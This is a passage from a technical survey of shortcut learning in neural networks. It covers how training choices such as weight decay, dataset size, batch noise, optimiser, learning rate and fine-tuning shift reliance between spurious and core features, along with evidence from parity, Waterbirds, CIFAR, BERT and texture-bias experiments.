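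*Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews the argument that sudden new abilities in language models are artefacts of all-or-nothing measures such as exact-match accuracy. Some reported jumps disappear under a smoother measure, but others remain when researchers look at continuous measures, the loss on single examples or internal activations. The survey also describes experiments in which many small components each changed gradually, yet their combined effect was abrupt. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

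The evidence for gradual change is fairly good in the parity networks, where Qiu and colleagues saw the core neurons' weights grow gradually. No comparable record of individual neurons supports the same claim for a network learning Waterbirds.

### The shortcut stays

The shortcut stays in the network after the core feature overtakes it. In the parity network, shortcut neurons still had an average last-layer weight of 0.97, compared with 1.53 for core neurons, even though the core feature now determined the answers. At high *p*, a refitted last layer could still recover the shortcut after much more training, and adding a penalty on large weights did not change this. At *p* of about 0.6, the network partly forgot the shortcut as it learned the core feature.

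The two-margin loss explains much of this. In the table, the best shortcut margin falls as the core margin grows, but slowly. *Complexity Matters* states that it goes to zero as the core margin grows without limit. The formula gives a different result, because for very large *c* the best *s* approaches

½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which is exactly half of the level at which the shortcut first settled. At *p* = 0.9 that is 1.10. While some loss remains, a network that has both features gains by leaning a little on the one that is right 90% of the time. At *p* = 0.6 the limit is only 0.20, so there is much less to keep.

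The network therefore still relies on the shortcut after the flip, although no answer in the example depends on it any longer. At *c* = 3, the margin is 4.16 on inputs where the features agree and 1.84 on inputs where they conflict. An input with an unusually faint core feature, one that contributed a margin below 1.16, would still get the shortcut's answer if the two features conflicted.

The slowdown also eases after the shortcut has settled. At *p* = 0.9, the gradient on the core feature starts at 0.36 of what it would be with the same core margin but no shortcut. This ratio rises to 0.51 by the crossing and later approaches 0.6.

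How much of the shortcut survives may depend on the learning rate. The parity runs used a small one, 0.0001. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large learning rates led networks to use core features more. Their tests included parity data of the same kind at *p* = 0.9.

### When the network learns both features together

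Networks don't always learn the shortcut before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues built a counterexample from staircase functions. A staircase of degree 3 adds up *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and outputs +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The first entry is already correlated with the output. Once the network has learned it, the product of the first two entries becomes easier to find, which in turn makes the product of all three easier to find. In a parity of two or more entries, no single entry is correlated with the output, so the network has no such starting point.

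This removes most of the shortcut's head start. In one run at *p* = 0.9, the shortcut was a staircase of degree 7 and the core feature a staircase of degree 14. By the paper's formulas, the correlation with the label is 0.25 for the first entry of the shortcut and 0.21 for the first entry of the core feature. By contrast, the early signals of the parity features of degree 4 and 10 differed by a factor of 16. The network starts to learn both staircases at about the same time, and how far it gets with each depends on their complexity and on *p*.

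Whether a network learns the shortcut first or learns both features together matters for methods that correct shortcuts without group labels. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong. If the first network has learned only the shortcut, those are the examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label. If it has learned some of both features, they are a mix of conflicting and non-conflicting examples.

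Qiu and colleagues scored four such methods by the overlap between the examples that each one flagged and the true conflicting examples. The score is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. On parities, coloured digits and Waterbirds, some stopping point gave a good match. They then tried two harder tasks:

- staircases of degree 10 (shortcut) and 14 (core), with 60,000 training examples and *p* = 0.9
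- photographs of cats and dogs (core) stacked with photographs of cars and trucks (shortcut), at *p* = 0.95

On these tasks, the overlap stayed below 0.5 no matter when the first network's training was stopped. The final networks were also tested on balanced data to measure how well they followed the core feature, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance.

| Training | Staircases | Stacked photographs |
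|---|---|---|
| Shortcut uninformative (*p* = 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Standard training | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Four methods that rely on early errors | −0.31 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

All four methods produced a worse network than standard training, but refitting the last layer helped on both tasks. Refitting does not depend on the order in which the network learned the features.

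The ordered sequence is not rare, despite the staircase result. The popular image benchmarks mostly pair a hard core feature with a much simpler shortcut, and networks trained on them from random weights behave like the parity network. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) again found that the part of the output driven by the shortcut settles much faster than the part driven by the core feature, and proved a version of this result for networks whose weights barely move. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) restricts its main analysis to shortcuts that emerge early in training. These results describe an important class of shortcuts, but that class partly reflects how researchers chose their benchmarks.

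Pretraining also changes the sequence, because it often supplies the core feature in advance. When Qiu and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, the networks followed the shortcut less throughout training, which left little for the core feature to overtake.

### When the shortcut is nearly perfect

The results for parities combine several separate calculations, each of which assumes that the previous stage went as expected. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved what happens over a whole training run on a simpler task. Each input has *d* entries of +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two entries, and the shortcut is the third, which equals the label with probability *p*. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, with both layers trained by SGD on fresh batches.

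The theorem covers an almost perfect shortcut. The fraction of conflicting examples must be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so *p* has to approach 1 as the inputs get longer. The trained network's accuracy then tends to 100% on agreeing inputs and to 0% on conflicting ones. Up to small factors, the training run is long enough for the same kind of network to learn the XOR without the shortcut. The proof divides training into three phases and uses *η* for the learning rate and *θ* for the size of the initial weights.

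| Phase | Approximate length in steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log *d* / *d*) / *η* | Each neuron's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | log log *d* / *η* | The shortcut weights grow exponentially until the shortcut decides nearly every answer |
| II | (log *d* / log log *d* + log(1/*θ*)) / *η* | Shortcut growth slows but continues, and the XOR weights hardly grow |

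In phase Ib, nothing suppresses the XOR feature yet. Its weights grow by the same percentage per step as the shortcut's weights, but they start smaller by a factor of about √*d*. Suppression begins in phase II, when agreeing inputs have a margin of about +*γ* and conflicting inputs a margin of about −*γ*. Growth in the XOR weights shrinks in proportion to e^(−*γ*), so the core feature becomes harder to learn as the shortcut's margin increases. This is gradient starvation again, now proved for a network that learns its own features.

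The shortcut weights grow at a rate proportional to *p* − σ(*γ*), so they stop growing when *γ* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the level Qiu and colleagues also derived. For a near-perfect shortcut, that level is so high that the run ends before the network reaches it. The theorem covers only this length of training, so it does not show that the XOR would stay suppressed if training continued. It is consistent with the parity network that eventually learned its core feature at *p* = 0.99.

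For a constant *p*, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation, which they call preliminary. They trained networks with 10 hidden neurons on inputs with 100 entries. When enough of the examples conflicted, the shortcut weights grew past their resting level and then shrank. The suppression weakened, and around step 500 several neurons began to learn the XOR. The trained networks classified both agreeing and conflicting inputs correctly. Neurons with large XOR weights had small shortcut weights, and vice versa. The number of XOR neurons rose with the share of conflicting examples, but shortcut neurons remained even when that share was large. These results, from a different task and research group, support the parity findings that the two features are in separate neurons and that the shortcut persists.

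The simplified calculation gives a time for the crossing. It describes a single neuron that starts with the shortcut at its resting level. The weight on the XOR then grows exponentially at the rate

*R* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

until it passes the weight on the shortcut. For an XOR weight that starts at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula puts the crossing at about step 250 for *p* = 0.9 and about step 1,180 for *p* = 0.99.

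That nearly fivefold delay is smaller than the ninefold drop in 4*p*(1 − *p*) between the same two values because the neuron in the calculation holds both features. Its output weight grows along with the shortcut, and the larger weight strengthens the gradient on the XOR. In the simulations, different neurons held the two features, so the shortcut would not strengthen the XOR's gradient in this way, and the formula may understate the delay at high *p*. There is still no proof for a whole network at constant *p*. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect one to need new techniques, because the margins no longer cluster around two equal and opposite values once the network starts to learn the XOR.

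## What pushes a network towards the core feature or back to the shortcut?

The parity networks eventually learned the core feature even at *p* = 0.99, but they had unlimited fresh examples. Most networks train on a fixed dataset, and the choice of optimiser, learning rate, batch size and penalty on large weights can change their accuracy on conflicting inputs by tens of percentage points.

### Weight decay and the agreement share

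Weight decay, the usual way to penalise large weights, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Truong and Truong (2026) propose in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* that this shrinkage makes networks abandon shortcuts.

Their argument assumes that many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and that those relying on the shortcut have a larger norm (the sum of the squared weights). It also assumes that training reaches a shortcut solution first. The loss is then near zero and produces almost no gradient, so weight decay becomes the main force on the weights. With learning rate *η* and decay strength *λ*, it multiplies the norm by about 1 − *ηλ* at each step. Up to a constant factor, the norm falls from the shortcut's level to the core feature's level after

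*T* = ln(*V*_shortcut / *V*_core) / (*ηλ*)

steps. For *η* = 0.001, *λ* = 0.1 and a threefold difference in norm, that is about 11,000 steps. The theory therefore predicts that a network with weak decay keeps the shortcut, one with intermediate decay switches late, and one with strong decay learns little of anything.

To test this, Truong and Truong trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. Each of the ten classes had its own colour, which appeared in a fraction *p* of its training images. They then tested the network on photographs without borders.

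| *p* | Accuracy without a border |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1 | 10.2% |

Accuracy at *p* = 1 is at chance. The decline is large and steady, but it doesn't favour this theory over others. Gradient starvation also predicts that a more reliable shortcut holds back learning of the core feature, and at *p* = 1 no training image penalises reliance on the border.

Varying the decay strength is a sharper test. All the runs below used *p* = 0.95. Batch normalisation, in the last row, rescales activations using their average and spread over a batch.

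| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18, no normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

The small network did best with the weakest decay, which was predicted to leave the shortcut in place. The larger networks did best at the intermediate strength, as predicted, beating weak decay by 4 and 10 points. The delay was predicted to scale with 1/*λ*, but it did not on these images.

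The norm is also a poor guide to which feature a network uses. A ResNet-18's norm fell 67% from its peak with group normalisation, which rescales activations within each image, and 66% with batch normalisation. Its accuracy without the border was 50.5% with group normalisation and 78.1% with batch normalisation.

The theory's predictions were less accurate on natural images. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 88.0% to 87.0%. On Waterbirds, it stayed between 7% and 9% at every decay strength. Truong and Truong attribute these failures to the norms of the two solutions not separating cleanly on these tasks, but they cannot yet predict from a task's properties whether the norms will separate.

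The weakest point is the assumption that the shortcut needs more weight. Truong and Truong argue that it does because a shortcut concentrates its signal in a few channels, whereas the core feature spreads over many. Spreading does save weight. If one input of size 1 must produce a score of 1, its weight is 1 and the squared norm is 1, while four such inputs can produce the same score with weights of 0.25 each and a squared norm of 0.25. But a single input of size 4 needs only one weight of 0.25, with a squared norm of 0.06. A large, highly available shortcut can therefore need less weight than the core feature. In the setting of Morwani and colleagues' theorem, the simplest feature gives the largest margin for a given amount of weight.

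The paper is also inconsistent about the shortcut's norm, which is the larger one in its formal definition but the smaller one in its explanation of why training reaches the shortcut first. It reports a 37-fold difference in norm on CelebA, but the difference is between networks trained with weak and strong weight decay, so it shows only that weight decay shrinks weights.

Other experiments also give conflicting results on whether weight decay increases or reduces reliance on shortcuts. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues got their worst Waterbirds network with a strong weight penalty, while Izmailov and colleagues got their worst CelebA networks without one. Weight decay affects this reliance, but no current theory predicts in which direction.

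### The amount of training data

Marty and colleagues explain the switch by the number of training examples. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. For a rule *r* and *N* examples, the expected length of the message in bits is

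*L*(*r*) + *N* × *H*(*r*)

where *L*(*r*) is the length of the rule's description and *H*(*r*) is the average cost of a label given the rule. For each label, this cost is −log₂ of the probability that the rule assigns to the correct answer. With two labels, a rule that is right 75% of the time, and states its confidence correctly, costs 0.81 bits per label. At 90% the cost is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits.

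Suppose a dataset offers three rules. A colour rule is right 75% of the time and takes 100 bits to describe. A shape rule, based on the core feature, is right only 90% of the time because some labels are wrong, and takes 5,000 bits. A third rule, which memorises a large set of watermarks that happen to go with the labels, is right 99% of the time and takes 50,000 bits. These invented figures give the following message lengths.

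| Training examples | Colour | Shape | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,500 | 50,100 |
| 50,000 | 40,700 | 28,400 | 54,000 |
| 500,000 | 405,700 | 239,500 | 90,400 |

The cheapest rule changes from colour to shape to watermarks as the dataset grows. A switch from rule *a* to a more complex rule *b* happens at

*N* = (*L*(*b*) − *L*(*a*)) / (*H*(*a*) − *H*(*b*))

which gives about 14,300 examples for the change to shape and 116,000 for the change to watermarks. If colour were right 85% of the time instead of 75%, shape would need about 34,800 examples to win. More data first helps and then harms, because the watermarks may mean nothing outside the training set.

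To apply this to real networks, Marty and colleagues measured *L* by training networks on growing samples of data in which only one feature predicted the label, then adding up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned that feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The measurement does not depend on which feature a network prefers when several are available, so using it to predict that preference is not circular.

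They tested the theory on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. Each image had a colour and a pattern in its rightmost column of pixels, both of which predicted the label to some degree. They trained a separate network for each dataset size and recorded the sizes at which the networks switched from relying mainly on one feature to relying mainly on another. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When the colour was less reliable, networks switched to the digit at a smaller dataset size. When the set of patterns was larger, they switched from the digit to the patterns at a larger dataset size.

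Networks did make the second switch. Their reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as they adopted the patterns. The changes were more gradual than the theory predicts, probably because a network can use part of one feature while learning another. The theory compares only rules that use separate features.

The same reasoning may explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' 2020 experiments did not use the slabs. The linear feature was uninformative in 10% of the 40,000 examples, so using the slabs could save at most about 4,000 bits. If the slab rule took more bits than that to describe, learning it would have made the total description longer. Nobody has measured the rule's description length, however, so this is only a possible explanation. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining helps because a pretrained network already contains part of the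 description of the core feature and needs fewer additional bits to learn the rest.

### Randomness in training

The compression account doesn't cover how training finds a rule. Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from the whole training set, while SGD uses a small random batch, which makes its steps noisier. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang argue that this noise favours the core feature.

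Their model assumes that training has already produced a core subnetwork and a shortcut subnetwork, which share no neurons and each recognise one feature. It can therefore explain which subnetwork later training strengthens, but not how a network first learns the core feature.

Each training example can be modeled as a player with two strategies. Its gradient mainly strengthens the core subnetwork under the core strategy and the shortcut subnetwork under the shortcut strategy. The player's payoff is the drop in that example's loss after a training step. Examples shift toward the strategy with the higher average payoff, and each one also switches at random with a small probability.

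The payoffs depend on how much training the core and shortcut subnetworks have had (*w*_c and *w*_s) and how much they interfere with each other (*γ*, between 0 and 1). The values below use *γ* = 0.5 and the starting point of the paper's simulations, *w*_c = 0.02 and *w*_s = 0.4.

| Strategy | Step strengthens the core subnetwork | Step strengthens the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 + *γw*_s − *w*_c = 1.18 | −*γ*(1 + *γw*_s − *w*_c) = −0.59 |
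| Shortcut | *γ*(1 − *w*_s − *γw*_c) = 0.295 | 1 − *w*_s − *γw*_c = 0.59 |

If every example follows the same strategy, none gains by switching alone. The examples gain more when they all follow the core strategy than when they all follow the shortcut strategy, because the shortcut subnetwork has already removed much of the loss that it can remove. But the core strategy is better than the shortcut strategy only when more than 57% of the examples follow it.

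With full-batch training, every example faces the same mix of strategies. Random switches must move 57% of the examples to shift the population from the shortcut to the core strategy, but only 43% to shift it back. Li, Gai and Zhang proved that, as random switches become rare, the whole population ends up on the shortcut strategy from any starting point.

Small batches change this because a few examples that follow the core strategy can land in the same batch. The training step then strengthens the core subnetwork, and those examples earn 1.18, while examples in the other batches earn 0.59. The core strategy can therefore spread from a handful of examples, and under the theorem for random batches, the whole population ends up following it. The theorem holds only while examples earn more when they all follow the core strategy than when they all follow the shortcut strategy. At *γ* = 0.5, this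 requires the shortcut subnetwork to have had more than a third as much training as the core subnetwork.

The experiment behind the model is much less dramatic than the theorems. Li, Gai and Zhang trained a fully connected network on coloured digits, with colour matching the digit in 90% of images (*p* = 0.9). On test images with the same mix, accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128. Colour alone would give 90%, so both networks used the digit's shape. Even if all their errors fell on conflicting images, accuracy on those images would be 71% and 81%. That gap could matter, but we can't tell from this test set how much of it is real, because only 10% of its images conflict.

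They also examined each example's gradient after training. These gradients grouped mainly by colour with full batches and mainly by digit with small batches. This is stronger evidence for the model than the accuracy figures are. However, the payoffs contain no term for *p*, which strongly affects the outcome in every other experiment.

Noise in the inputs had the opposite effect to noise from small batches. When Li, Gai and Zhang added random noise to the pixels, the networks relied more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation between images and digit category for 17%. Their analysis shows why the stronger feature survives noise better. If a feature has strength *β* in the matrix of similarities between images and the noise has strength *σ*, the leading directions of the noisy matrix retain a fraction

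1 − *σ*²/*β*²

of the feature, or essentially none if *β* is below *σ*. With noise of 1, features of strength 2 and 1.2 keep 75% and 31%. Raise the noise to 1.5 and the stronger one keeps 44%, while the weaker one disappears.

### The optimiser

Batch noise and the optimiser also interact. With SGD, the network learns the feature with the strongest early signal fastest. Adam rescales its steps, so weights with a weak signal that is consistent across batches move almost as fast as those with a strong one.

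In 2025, Vasudeva and colleagues proved that, for a two-input problem similar to the linear feature and 3-slab described earlier, gradient descent with very small steps aligns every neuron with the linear input. A simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient instead gives some neurons equal weight on both inputs, which produces a bent boundary that makes fewer mistakes. Their loss function weights every example equally throughout training, so gradient starvation does not contribute to the difference.

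They then trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, with a red patch on the 0s and a green patch on the rest. When they swapped the patch colours at test time, the network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and the one trained with Adam scored 86%. In a task with staircase functions, they refitted the last layer to recover each feature, as Qiu and colleagues had done. The correlation with the core feature was 0.51 after SGD and 0.87 after Adam, while the correlation with the shortcut was 0.78 after SGD and 0.36 after Adam. Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

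Adam's advantage depends on the shortcut being the stronger feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows this in experiments with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of the update across all directions of a weight matrix. The networks classified handwritten digits with an extra pixel that served as a shortcut. When the pixel was faint, SGD beat both Muon and Adam because it favours the dominant feature, which was the digit. As the pixel became brighter, the order reversed, because SGD concentrated on the pixel while Muon learned both features at once.

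*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) adds that Muon learns different features in parallel with the full batch, but with small batches it learns the stronger feature first, as SGD does. The paper did not test shortcuts. If its result also applies to them, small batches would increase Muon's preference for a dominant shortcut, whereas Li, Gai and Zhang's theory predicts that small batches favour the core feature. Both may be right, since they concern different optimisers, but small batches are unlikely to reduce shortcut reliance in all cases.

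### Learning rate and network size

Learning rate has one of the largest effects. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits at *p* = 0.975 and tested them on images where colour carried no information. Accuracy differed between the best and worst learning rates by about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. The largest difference across all their experiments was about 50 points. Higher rates generally gave better accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable.

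They attribute the benefit of a high learning rate to confident mistakes. A high learning rate makes weights and output scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut. Suppose *p* = 0.95 and the shortcut gives every agreeing example a margin of *k* and every conflicting example −*k*. At *k* = 1, the conflicting examples account for 18% of the total loss. At *k* = 5, they account for 98%, although they are only 5% of the data, so the next steps push hard against the shortcut. At a low learning rate, this pressure stays weak, and the network can memorise the conflicting examples while keeping the shortcut.

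The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. Networks did better on unbiased tests if conflicting examples had supplied a larger share of the loss at some point in training, but this is only a correlation, and a high learning rate also changes many other things. Norm-hierarchy theory does not explain the result, since most of these runs used no weight decay and their weights grew faster at high learning rates.

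In the ResNet-18 comparisons, raising the learning rate worked as well as or better than changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties when accuracy, use of the core feature and robustness to removing neurons were considered together. The effect of raising the learning rate also appeared with Adam and in a vision transformer trained on CelebA.

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) reports the opposite for convolutional networks, which adopted artificial shortcuts less completely at lower learning rates. The mechanism proposed by Barsbey and colleagues depends on conflicting examples, so a high rate would not help in this way if the shortcut always matched the label. A slower network may also have learned less of the shortcut by the end of training. Direct comparisons at several values of *p* would settle which explanation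 is right. Suhail and colleagues also found that vision transformers made almost no use of the real content of the images when a shortcut was present, especially transformers without positional encodings, which mark the position of each image tile.

Network size has no consistent effect of its own. The results on coloured digits suggest that larger networks are more sensitive to the learning rate, so comparing sizes at one fixed rate can mislead. In Truong and Truong's border experiment, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights scored 69.8% without normalisation, and the small network with 288,000 weights scored 61.6%. But the larger network's accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 78.1% depending on the normalisation used, a wider range than the gap between the two networks.

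### Further training on clean data

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that fine-tuning a network on data without a shortcut often leaves the shortcut intact. They placed a small box on CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that indicated the class. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 with the box on 60% of the images, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes.

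The table gives accuracy on four versions of the test images. The last column is for images with a different photograph but the same box, so a high score there means that the network relies on the box.

| Method | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
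| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks classified images without a box well, but they still followed the box when one was present. Testing only on images without a box would have missed this.

The made-up Waterbirds score *s* = *u*·*b* + *v*·*g* shows why. The gradient on the background's weight *v* is proportional to *g*. An image with no background cue has *g* = 0, so training on it leaves *v* unchanged. Removing reliance on a shortcut requires examples where the shortcut is present but points to the wrong label. DFR refits the last layer on such examples, which is why retraining the last layer works well in DFR but poorly in this table.

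Lubana and colleagues explain their results by how the loss changes along the straight path between two trained networks, which is traced by averaging their weights in gradually changing proportions. The loss may stay low all the way or rise in the middle. Fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates usually produced a network connected to the original by a low-loss path, and the two responded to the box in the same way. Large learning rates produced a rise in loss along the path and a network that ignored the box. They turned this into a remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately raises the loss along the path and pulls together the average activations of images with and without the box. On CIFAR-10 it nearly removed the reliance on the box, but it needs images both with and without a known shortcut. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90% of training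 images had a box, accuracy with the photograph replaced was still 46.0%.

Fine-tuning changed the network more when the original training had taught it less about the objects. As the share of training images with a box rose from 60% to 90%, the score with the photograph replaced, measured after fine-tuning at the medium learning rate, fell from 83.4% to 46.6%. When every training image had an informative box, fine-tuning changed the network's behaviour even at a small rate, because the network had learned nothing useful about the objects and needed new features to classify the clean images.

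Large learning rates have a drawback when the original network has good features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that fine-tuning a whole pretrained network can do worse than training only a new last layer when the test data is very different from the training data. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training examples more than those of other inputs, so the two no longer match. This happens even at an infinitesimally small learning rate. Training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

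The same two-stage method, in the fourth row of the 2023 results, left the network strongly reliant on the box. Protecting a pretrained network's features preserves its shortcuts as well as its useful features. Freeze then Train (Ye and colleagues, 2023) also depends on the pretrained features being free of the shortcut, since it protects features that the network learned from ImageNet before it encountered the shortcut.

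### Movement back to the shortcut

Most of these experiments compare separately trained networks. They show that different conditions lead to different features, but not that a network which already relies on the core feature would later return to the shortcut.

The clearest shift after a change in training data was in Shah and colleagues' slab networks (2020), which began to use a linear feature as well once the data contained one. With unchanged data, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that the last layer shifted its weight towards the shortcut during long runs of Group DRO. That method constantly changes how much each group counts in training, so the result may not apply to standard training.

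The switch from digits to patterns in the compression experiments is also an observation, but it happened between networks trained on different amounts of data. The patterns were more complex than the digits, so this was not a return to a simple shortcut.

A return to the shortcut within a single standard run on unchanged data is still only a prediction. Li, Gai and Zhang's theorem for full-batch training implies such a return, because the population of examples reaches the shortcut strategy even if every example starts on the core strategy. In their simulations, the core subnetwork overtakes the shortcut at low input noise but not at high noise. The shortcut starts ahead in both cases, so neither shows a return to it. They also expect a switch from the shortcut to the core feature to be difficult, because a network that has learned a lot about the shortcut early in training is hard to move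 off it. One could test the predicted return by training with small batches until the core feature determines the answers on inputs where the two features conflict, then continuing on the same data with full batches.

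## What changes on inputs where the two features disagree?

If a network switches from using only the shortcut to using only the core feature, its accuracy on conflicting inputs rises from 0% to 100%. Its accuracy on data like the training set may hardly move, because few of those inputs conflict. Write *A* for accuracy on agreeing inputs and *C* for accuracy on conflicting inputs. Accuracy on ordinary test data is then

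*p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

and the full switch raises it by only 1 − *p*.

| *p* | Ordinary accuracy, shortcut only | Lowest average loss, shortcut only | Expected conflicting inputs in a test set of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.325 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.199 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.056 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 0.008 | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A network that uses a perfect core feature scores 100% in every row, with a loss near zero. In the two-margin example at *p* = 0.9, ordinary accuracy would jump ten points at the crossing point. At *p* = 0.999 it would jump a tenth of a point, and a random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no conflicting inputs. Real networks also make unrelated mistakes. If a network is right 90% of the time, its score on 1,000 inputs varies by about one point from sampling alone.

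A small change on agreeing inputs can also cancel a large opposite change on conflicting inputs in the overall test score. At *p* = 0.95, a one-point gain on agreeing inputs cancels a 19-point loss on conflicting ones. At *p* = 0.99, it cancels a 99-point loss. A network could therefore go back to relying on the shortcut while its test score stayed level or rose.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

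D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases like Colored MNIST, where the most accurate network has to use the shortcut. Repeated training runs should fail in the same way in those cases, but they can fail differently when the procedure is underspecified.

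To test for this, they retrained networks and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Fifty ResNet-50s averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the original images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. However, pixelation does not make a shortcut and a core feature disagree, so this result concerns changed conditions in general.

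In their language experiment, which comes closer to the question, they trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The shortcut was the association between professions and gender. For each profession, they measured how much more similar the network rated a sentence like "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A network that ignored gender would show no correlation.

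Across the runs, the gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, identifying what a pronoun referred to, the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The rank correlation between ordinary performance and reliance on gender was 0.21 in the first task and 0.08 in the second, neither clearly different from zero.

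More recent networks show the same contrast. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on CivilComments with three seeds. Average accuracy was 92.59% (standard deviation 0.02 points), and worst-group accuracy was 58.97% (standard deviation 1.32 points).

### Shape against texture

The best-known conflicting inputs are the blended pictures that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to combine these into 1,280 images in 16 categories. People viewed each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on the category they saw.

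The figures below count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People and networks had both recognised almost all of the unblended pictures, so accuracy on those gave no hint of the difference.

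Geirhos and colleagues also showed that ordinary ImageNet accuracy depends little on overall shape. They restricted a ResNet-50 to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so it could not relate distant parts of an image. On ImageNet, the correct label was among its five highest-scoring answers 86.4% of the time, against 92.9% for the full network. When they trained and tested both networks on stylised images, where local texture no longer predicts the label, the scores fell to 48.9% and 79.0% respectively, widening the gap from 6.5 points to about 30.

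Later work disputes how much the blended images show about texture, partly because the blending also covered the background. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background changed from white back to its blended texture. Burgert and colleagues also note that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

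Their own tile-scrambling test used written names instead of icons. People kept 76% of their original accuracy, compared with 28% for the standard ResNet-50 and 62% for one trained with a modern recipe. People still did better than both networks, but much of the gap depends on how the network was trained. The blended images are still good evidence that systems with equal accuracy can behave differently, but weaker evidence that the difference is a preference for texture.

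### Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two deliberate shortcuts, where Waterbirds has one. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the extra object (a fire hydrant or a cow, for example) each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of training images, and both conflict in 0.25%.

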